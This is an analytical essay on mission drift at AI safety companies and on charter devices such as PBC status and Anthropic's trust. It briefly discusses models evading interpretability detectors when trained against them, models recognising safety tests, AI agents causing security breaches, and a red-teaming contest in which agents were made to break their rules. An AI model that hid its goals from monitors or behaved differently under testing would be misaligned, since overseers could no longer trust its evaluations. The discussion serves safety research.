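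Conjecture said it made this change for safety reasons, because it doubted that anyone would understand large models in time and wanted to build systems that were understandable from the start. Ought had similar hopes for process supervision. Customers might also value such systems, and by the end of 2024 Conjecture was presenting the idea as a roadmap for "cognitive software", in which AI does small jobs inside programs that people can read and test.

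Verbalize, a transcription tool that Conjecture released in 2023, is much harder to justify on safety grounds. Turning speech into text teaches a company almost nothing about controlling advanced AI, so Verbalize could help the mission only by earning money for research. Hobbhahn warned about this arrangement later that year.

Leahy stopped running Conjecture in 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. Conjecture needed sales and ControlAI doesn't, so the move gives no sign that he was drifting towards what customers reward. He has warned about human extinction throughout.

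The interpretability work that Conjecture dropped included sparse autoencoders, which became one of the field's standard tools. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on them at Conjecture, co-founded Apollo and then joined Goodfire, so the field kept his expertise but Conjecture and its investors lost it. A company that changes its plans every year or so may give up good research just before others see its value, though nonprofits make this mistake too.

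### Goodfire: from debugging models to designing them

Eric Ho, whose 2023 post drew Hobbhahn's warning, later co-founded Goodfire. He had left RippleMatch, a recruiting company he also co-founded, because he worried about catastrophic risks from AI. His co-founder Dan Balsam shared that worry, according to Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm. Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's interpretability team, joined them as chief scientist.

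Goodfire was already a PBC when it announced its seed round in August 2024. It planned to sell tools that let developers look inside a model, find out why it misbehaved and edit it, and said it aimed "to mitigate catastrophic risks" (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's announcement of its Series B, reported work with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization.

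| Date | Money | Work that Goodfire emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million seed round | Tools for understanding and debugging AI models |
| 2025 | $50 million Series A | Interpretability research |
| February 2026 | $150 million Series B at a $1.25 billion valuation | A platform for shaping models and making scientific discoveries |
| November 2026 | Report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion | |

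The scientific discoveries are furthest from the original purpose. Goodfire studied a biological model from the company Prima Mente and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. These could be very valuable to patients, but finding them does little directly to prevent an AI catastrophe. Goodfire argues that the same tools serve both purposes, and that using them on practical problems helps it learn whether they work. This fits Hobbhahn's idea of transfer between problems. But studying a model of human cells can't show whether Goodfire's tools would detect deception, because that kind of model doesn't deceive people.

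Goodfire's work on training is closer to its original purpose, and more controversial. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath gives the example of a model trained on maths problems written in pirate slang, which gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to split each change that training makes to a model into labelled parts, so that developers can keep the maths and discard the slang. The same approach might let them keep useful skills and discard harmful tendencies. In one experiment, Goodfire used it to halve a model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

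Critics object that interpretability may be the best way to check whether a model is secretly misaligned, and that training against the check could ruin it, because passing would then reveal little about the model. One commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argued that such training would only move bad behaviour into parts of the model that nobody understands.

McGrath accepts that the danger is real. In the hallucination experiment, Goodfire ran its detector on a frozen copy of the model, so that the model in training couldn't easily learn to evade it. The detector still worked on the trained model. He also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. These are sensible precautions, but hallucinations are a fairly easy case because people can check the facts. If a model learned to hide a plan from both sets of tools, there might be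 nothing to check the result against.

It isn't clear how much of this Goodfire does for paying customers. One critic had heard from people close to the company that training was crucial to its sales. Another commenter had never seen it used for a real customer, and reported that McGrath had confirmed this account. Goodfire said in February that it was "beginning to invest more energy into" training. If customers come to pay mainly for better-behaved models, the company will have a financial reason to believe the method is safe.

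Goodfire has also continued research that is clearly related to safety. Safety tests can be misleading if a model realizes it is being tested, and in June 2026 Goodfire published a way to monitor for this. Few hospitals or software companies would ask for such monitoring, though an AI developer might. In September, Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open models to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

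At least one AI developer, OpenAI, was very interested in Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times after OpenAI's agents caused security breaches in the summer of 2026 and its staff struggled to understand why. The Information also reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. Cammarata was still an outsider when he praised Goodfire in its 2024 seed announcement, and he now works there.

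OpenAI's interest in Goodfire supports Hobbhahn's view that serious AI failures create demand for serious safety research. It also shows how the largest customer could suddenly change a safety company's purpose by buying it. If OpenAI owned Goodfire, it could decide which problems the researchers studied and whether OpenAI's competitors could use the results. Goodfire could also no longer be an independent assessor of OpenAI, a role it agreed to take on in November.

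### Customers who want attacks found, and insurers who pay for failures

Some products fit the mission better. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, attacks its customers' AI systems to find weaknesses and sells defences against such attacks. In a public competition it ran in 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. Customers want Gray Swan to find as many weaknesses as possible, and so does anyone worried about misuse. This work is less useful for addressing misalignment, because the attacks come from people and not from the model itself.

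The AI Underwriting Company, another of Hobbhahn's examples, sets safety standards for AI and provides insurance. An insurer pays when a customer's AI agent causes damage, so it has a strong reason to insist on precautions that work. But an insurer with $100 million can lose no more than that, whether an accident costs $200 million or kills a large part of humanity. It therefore has almost no financial reason to work harder at preventing the worst accidents than ordinary ones.

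### Drift or a change of mind

A change counts as mission drift only if it lasts and moves an organization away from its stated purpose and towards what its customers or funders reward. A new agenda alone isn't proof of drift, because safety researchers should change their plans when they learn something. Conjecture's move into transcription qualifies if it took people away from research for long. Apollo's move from evaluations towards the science of scheming doesn't, because it was a move away from work that is easier to sell.

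A useful test of a company's reason for changing its research is whether it would also convince someone who owned no shares. If the company drops a method because it failed on larger models, other researchers can examine the evidence, but if it drops the method because customers didn't want it, they learn about the market and not about whether the method reduces risk. Lack of demand can still be a good reason to stop selling a product, or even to drop research that was pointless from the start.

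A company can give a plausible excuse for almost any single decision, so it is more revealing to look at several together. If a company's changes of plan were equally likely to help or hurt its revenue, five in a row would all help only about 3 percent of the time. A company could make itself easier to judge by naming, before it has a product, the research it would continue even if nobody paid for it. It could then publish each year how many people and how much computing power that research gets. Goodfire's announcements don't give these figures, so outsiders can see that it still publishes safety research but not whether the share of its resources going to that research is shrinking.

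### Evidence from hospitals and small loans

Too few AI safety groups have become companies to study statistically, but researchers have compared many more organizations in older fields. In *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) looked at 237 US hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010. They compared these hospitals' results in the two years before and the two years after conversion with those of 631 similar hospitals that didn't convert.

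Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the hospitals that converted and by 0.4 points at the others. Changes in death rates among patients on Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people, did not differ significantly between the two groups. The converted hospitals also did not start treating a smaller share of poor, Black or Hispanic patients. The owners seem to have made more money without abandoning the hospitals' purpose, at least for two years.

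Microfinance, which means small loans to poor people, is a closer parallel because many lenders began as charities and later sought investors. If arranging a loan costs $50, that is half of a $100 loan but only 5 percent of a $1,000 one, so a lender that wants profit has a reason to look for richer customers. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm's *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010) used average loan size as its main sign of this shift, with data on 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years.

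Average loans hadn't grown across the industry, but lenders that made more profit per customer tended to make larger loans, as did lenders with higher costs. Mersland and Strøm concluded that lenders could best avoid mission drift by becoming more efficient. Their sample included lenders of every legal form, so the results don't isolate the effect of becoming a company.

Both studies give reason to doubt that seeking profit always ruins a mission, but they probably understate the risk for AI safety companies. A hospital's patients are the people it is supposed to help, and regulators can count how many of them die. A safety company mostly sells to businesses, while the people it hopes to protect are the general public, who pay nothing and can't tell whether its research is working. Hospitals and lenders also knew what their customers needed before converting. Many safety companies are still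 looking for a product, so investors and customers have far more room to change what those companies do. Few hospitals have had to promise investors the growth that venture-funded software companies promise.

### Grants bend agendas too

Nonprofits choose projects partly to please funders, and researchers may choose topics to get into prestigious conferences. When Coefficient supplies most of the money, applicants have good reason to propose projects its staff already like. Researchers can spend years on work that convinces grantmakers and colleagues but that nobody uses.

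Woods may still be right that customers usually distort research more than grantmakers do. A grantmaker can decide to pay for theory, governance or the study of a danger that hasn't appeared yet, while a business has little reason to buy any of them. But if the grantmaker's view of the problem is wrong, dozens of the nonprofits it funds may make the same mistake. A company with many customers could continue research that Coefficient rejected if its managers were willing to spend the profits on it.

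## Charter rules meant to protect the mission

A company can spend its profits on research no customer wants, but only if its directors choose to and its shareholders don't replace them for it. Both depend largely on the charter, the founding document that states the company's purpose and divides up its votes. Several AI safety companies have written protections for their missions into their charters. Most started with public benefit corporation (PBC) status under the law of Delaware, where US startups usually incorporate.

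### What Delaware requires of a PBC

Delaware created the PBC in August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* currently requires the charter to identify the company as a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost any good effect on people other than shareholders, including the reduction of a harm, so "making AI systems less likely to deceive people" would qualify.

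The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute doesn't rank or weight the three.

Delaware's public benefit corporation law gives directors a lot of protection when they balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's mission and other interests. Their decision satisfies their duty to shareholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Owning shares in the company isn't a conflict by itself. Delaware companies can also excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. Unless a director had a conflict or the charter provides otherwise, poor balancing doesn't count as disloyal.

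At least once every two years, the company has to send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of that progress. But the board picks the standards, and the company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its own rules require it. A safety company could promise in its charter to publish the statement every year, and could make the number of people doing research it doesn't sell one of the standards.

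Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. The company's intended beneficiaries can't sue, because that status alone doesn't mean directors owe them a duty.

A nonprofit that sells its research has another reason to take shares in return. If it keeps at least 2 percent of a private spin-out, it can sue when the directors ignore the mission. Apollo's nonprofit took only cash, so it doesn't have this right.

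Delaware law originally required the approval of two-thirds of a PBC's shares to drop the status. It also gave appraisal rights to shareholders who objected to a company becoming a PBC, which let them demand a fair price for their stock. The state has since removed both rules. A PBC can now drop the status like any other part of its charter, which normally takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the votes. Investors with a majority could therefore replace the directors and then remove the status, unless the charter sets a higher threshold or gives somebody a veto.

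A charity organized as a nonprofit corporation without shares still can't merge with a Delaware PBC, so it has to sell or license its work instead.

### A contract that would end a line of research

Suppose a PBC's charter names reducing deception by AI as its public benefit. Six of its 30 staff study whether models hide their goals, and nobody pays for that work. The company has $5 million in cash and loses $2 million a year. A large bank then offers a contract that would bring in $3 million a year in profit, but the company would need those six researchers to do the work, which would end their research.

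The five directors read the financial forecasts and the research plan. None has a connection to the bank. They vote three to two to refuse the contract, and an investor with 10 percent of the shares sues. The investor would very probably lose, because the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and a sensible person could decide that the research was worth more than the contract.

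If one director had voted the other way, the company would have taken the contract. A foundation that owns 3 percent of the shares might then have sued to protect the mission, but it would very probably have lost. A sensible person could decide that the company would do more good with a $1 million surplus than if it ran out of money in two and a half years. The researchers, and donors who paid for their earlier work, couldn't have sued unless they owned enough shares.

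The directors would face more legal risk if one of them owned part of the bank, or if the board had never discussed the research. Even then, a court would look more at how they made the decision than at whether it was right for AI safety.

The duty allows directors to put the mission first but rarely requires them to. A company that wants to require it needs a more definite rule, such as a charter provision that at least 15 percent of spending goes to research on deception. Directors couldn't weigh that minimum against other interests. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is also stricter than the statute, because it requires directors to ignore profit in safety decisions. But a fixed rule can become harmful if the research it requires stops being useful, and investors have more reason to object to it.

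### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which was never a nonprofit, combined PBC status with an outside body that chooses directors. In 2023 it gave a trust a special class of shares, Class T, that would let the trustees elect a gradually growing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Class T carries no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested".

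loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out from the company's charter who controlled the board shortly before the listing. The trust elected four of the seven directors. Holders of common shares elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares elected one.

The trust had the right to appoint four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three trust directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. The trust's latest appointee, Vas Narasimhan, had joined only in April, so all four of its seats had been filled for less than seven weeks. The right to appoint a director gives the trust little power while the seat is empty, and in October nobody outside the trust seemed able to make the trustees fill it sooner.

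The trustees also choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. One of the five seats was empty in late October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. None of them is mainly an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a body for good governance, not AI safety.

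It isn't entirely clear how much the trustees can do besides elect directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. The two accounts may be compatible, because the charter that loops studied required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then try to stop those steps through its directors.

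Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a record sale of $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). For the listing, the company added two more special classes:

- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Selling more stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, and it lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.
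- **Class E** goes to employees other than the founders, who can vote only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these in September as tie-breaking votes.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. Class F shares let them do this without giving up the votes they would lose by donating ordinary shares.

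The trust elects most of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive, while the founders' votes decide most questions that go to shareholders. A merger or a change to the charter normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so neither the trust nor the founders should be able to make one alone. Public shareholders have little say in any of this. The company warns in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

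The rules on who can override the trust have apparently changed. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could do so, a power Fortune (2026) called a kill switch. loops found no such power in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the trust is now less protected from the company's insiders, whom it is supposed to supervise, than from outside investors.

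Anthropic has also planned for a time without either group. When Class F lapses, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The staggered terms slow down anyone trying to replace the directors. If someone not committed to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions alone would probably be weak protection, because the new holder could elect directors who weigh the public benefit against other interests differently.

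### Who appoints, removes, amends and sues

Anthropic uses three of the five devices in the table below. The two it doesn't use are mission seats and a golden share held by a nonprofit. A golden share gives its owner special control rights, however small the owner's stake in the company. OpenAI's golden shares are called Class N shares, but they are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name.

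| Device | Who appoints? | Who can remove? | Who can amend? | Who can sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC duty | Shareholders elect the directors | Shareholders | The board and a majority of votes | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of listed stock if less |
| Outside trust (Anthropic) | Trustees elect most directors and choose new trustees | The trust can remove its directors; rules for removing trustees were unpublished in October | Formerly a supermajority of investors could end it; founders and employees can now reportedly overrule it | Shareholders can sue directors; rules for suing trustees were unpublished in October |
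| Nonprofit golden share (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | The company needs the nonprofit's consent, and the nonprofit must warn California | Attorneys general, as well as shareholders |
| Mission seats (Apollo) | Not announced | Not announced | Probably the board and shareholders, unless the charter gives someone a veto | Shareholders, under the PBC duty |
| Founder super-voting shares (Luthien, Anthropic) | Founders, for the seats their votes decide | Founders, for the same seats | Rarely anyone without the founders' consent | Shareholders, including over disloyalty by the founders |

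Only the golden share gives a public official a clear reason to intervene, because a charity owns the shares. An attorney general can act without owning stock or worrying about its price. This is an advantage of keeping a nonprofit parent, at least for a company large enough to get an official's attention.

Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees, and the directors of a nonprofit parent often choose new directors too. This keeps investors out, but it can also shield the group from criticism. If a majority loses interest in the mission, it can choose new members who share its view. A company could reduce this risk by letting different outside bodies fill different seats, though this would lead to more vacancies and arguments.

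### Weiss and AI Now on who really has power

The table shows only formal powers. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2026), Weiss argues that these powers are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. The article examines structures that give control to "alignment stewards," Weiss's term for outsiders with no financial stake, such as OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trustees.

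Weiss's first objection is that investors, founders and large technology companies have informal control because they supply money, computing power or knowledge that a startup can't do without. Even stewards who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Amazon and Google, for instance, hold Anthropic shares without votes, but Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, so it has reason to listen to its suppliers even if they can't vote.

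He also doubts that good intentions make stewards good at the job. A company may release a dangerous model because its managers put profit first, or because they didn't notice the danger. Outsiders help with the first problem but may make the second worse, since they usually know less about the product than its founders. This objection seems stronger against part-time trustees from other fields than against someone like Paul Christiano at the OpenAI Foundation, but even an expert needs time and access to information.

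Profit caps, such as the one OpenAI dropped in 2025, have different weaknesses. A technology company may invest to get early access to a startup's research or to sell it computing power, and a cap on its shares doesn't limit those gains. A cap can also make investors less willing to take financial risks for a better future. Suppose an investor can receive no more than $100 million and the company has two choices:

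- A quick release makes the investor's stake worth $100 million for certain.
- A year of safety work gives it an even chance of being worth $300 million, because customers trust the product, or $40 million, because a competitor gets there first.

The safety work is worth $170 million on average without a cap, so the investor should prefer it to the quick release. The cap lowers that average to $70 million, which makes the quick release look better.

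With different numbers, a cap can easily encourage caution. If the quick release had an even chance of earning $300 million or nothing, and the safety work were guaranteed to earn $100 million, an investor without a cap would prefer the quick release, but one with a cap would prefer the safety work. Weiss's argument therefore shows that a cap doesn't reliably encourage caution, but not that it generally encourages haste.

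Weiss thinks PBC status adds little, because directors of ordinary Delaware companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will help shareholders in the long run. Judges rarely second-guess them, and startup investors, who want a good reputation among founders, seldom sue. He also worries that unusual structures scare away investors and talent. He concludes that policymakers should examine how power works in each company before they require or defend any particular structure.

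The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and often criticizes the industry, published a harsher assessment on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary for-profit company. All three promise to benefit humanity, but she finds that despite their different structures they "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tensions in favour of financial interest. She attributes much of this to the cost of AI. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

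If Google, which has no special structure, behaves much like the two companies that have one, the structures probably matter less than their designers hoped. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow its AI development unless the rest of the industry does too, which partly supports Lévesque.

But three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same customers, chips and researchers. A structure could change decisions at a company under less pressure and have no visible effect at these three. It could also prevent some bad decisions before outsiders hear about them. And a decision that makes money doesn't always go against the mission, because a safer product can sell better. Cases in which safety clearly cost a company a lot are the most informative, but there are few of them.

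### Cover for directors who already care

Even if these rules don't make anyone care about safety, they may protect directors who already care from investors who don't. On this view, the balancing duty is meant to let willing directors act, so it isn't a flaw that it compels so little.

Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) matters most when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so high that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a PBC could also have weighed the effect on the public. Directors of an ordinary company can often refuse to sell at all, but once they decide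 to sell control for cash, they must generally seek the best price under Delaware law.

Goodfire, a safety company and PBC, could face this choice if OpenAI went ahead with its reported idea of buying it. Goodfire's directors could refuse in order to keep the company independent, or accept a lower price from a buyer who would let the research continue. Weiss is probably right that PBC status adds little to everyday decisions about research budgets, but it can matter more in a sale, because a sale can end the mission.

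Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) seems to do little to deter investors. The founder of one AI safety company reported that its seed investors didn't mind its PBC status. Consistent with this, Apollo and Goodfire both raised seed rounds as PBCs. Anthropic's record share sale also suggests that investors don't avoid unusual structures, though few companies have as much to offer them.

However, seed investors may not mind PBC status because it restricts them so little. They might still reject a trust that controls a majority of the board, or a mission director who can veto a sale. Founders could find out by asking for these stronger terms when several investors are competing to get into a round, since that is when they can most easily turn down an investor who refuses.

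### When money runs short

A company with four months of cash may have only one investor, who will put in $20 million if the company gives up its protections. PBC status is the easiest to remove because that needs only the board's approval and a majority of shareholder votes. The directors can reasonably argue that a bankrupt company helps no one. A mission director can object but can be outvoted. Founders with super-voting shares can refuse, but they may lose their jobs and most of their wealth if the company then fails.

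The members of a trust or nonprofit parent have less to lose personally by refusing, so it should hold out longer. But Weiss expects stewards to yield in this situation. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, a nonprofit whose endowment is mostly the company's shares also has a financial reason to yield. One person interviewed by Fortune wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen their agreement if its structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

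None of the five devices helps much if the company becomes insolvent. Its lenders are paid before any shareholders, and whoever buys its software and data isn't bound by its charter. Keeping enough cash to cover a year's spending may protect the mission better than another clause would. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, so it isn't short of money now, but it has promised to spend about six times that much on computing.

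### When staff side with investors

The 2023 crisis at OpenAI showed that a board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, cites the crisis when asking who at Anthropic could say no when commercial interests conflict with the mission. Anthropic's trust has the same weakness as OpenAI's nonprofit, because the directors it elects also need staff who are willing to stay.

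If Anthropic's founders and employees can legally use their shares to overrule the trust, staff who oppose its decision have an alternative to threatening to resign. That may make a revolt less chaotic and could keep the company together. But it would also make the trust easier to defeat, and those employees own stock that might lose value if the trust delayed a product.

Super-voting shares wouldn't have helped the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman, because these shares protect founders, and the employees were supporting a founder against the board. The shares are more useful if the founders want to stop something profitable and everyone else wants to continue. The founders would win that vote, but employees might still quit.

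In such a dispute, PBC status would protect directors from a lawsuit but wouldn't stop staff from resigning. Staff would have little reason to revolt against a mission director, though, because that director is already in the minority. The director's main leverage would still be the threat to resign publicly.

### When anyone can buy the shares

Listing lets more shareholders sue to enforce the PBC duty. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, the 2 percent stake otherwise required would cost $30 billion, but shareholders in a listed company can sue with $2 million of stock. A small foundation could afford that, and so could an investor who thinks the company spends too much on safety. Either would still have to overcome the generous protection for directors. The few other listed PBCs, such as Warby Parker and Lemonade, are much smaller, so they offer little guidance on how courts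 would treat a dispute at Anthropic.

If a listed PBC has no special votes, anyone who buys a majority of its shares can elect new directors. Class T and Class F should prevent that at Anthropic as long as both exist, and OpenAI's golden shares should do the same after it lists. Investors seem willing to accept such terms. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Strong companies may be better able to demand these terms, so the figures don't show that the terms helped.

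These votes don't stop the share price from influencing decisions at either Anthropic or OpenAI. A mission seat on the board offers even less protection after a listing unless the charter reserves it, because public shareholders could elect someone else at the next annual meeting.

Most small safety companies are more likely to be bought by a larger company than to go public. A buyer that owns all the shares can immediately rewrite the charter, so protecting the mission depends on who can block the sale. OpenAI's nonprofit and Luthien's founders can block a sale, but Apollo's mission directors can't, as far as the company has announced.
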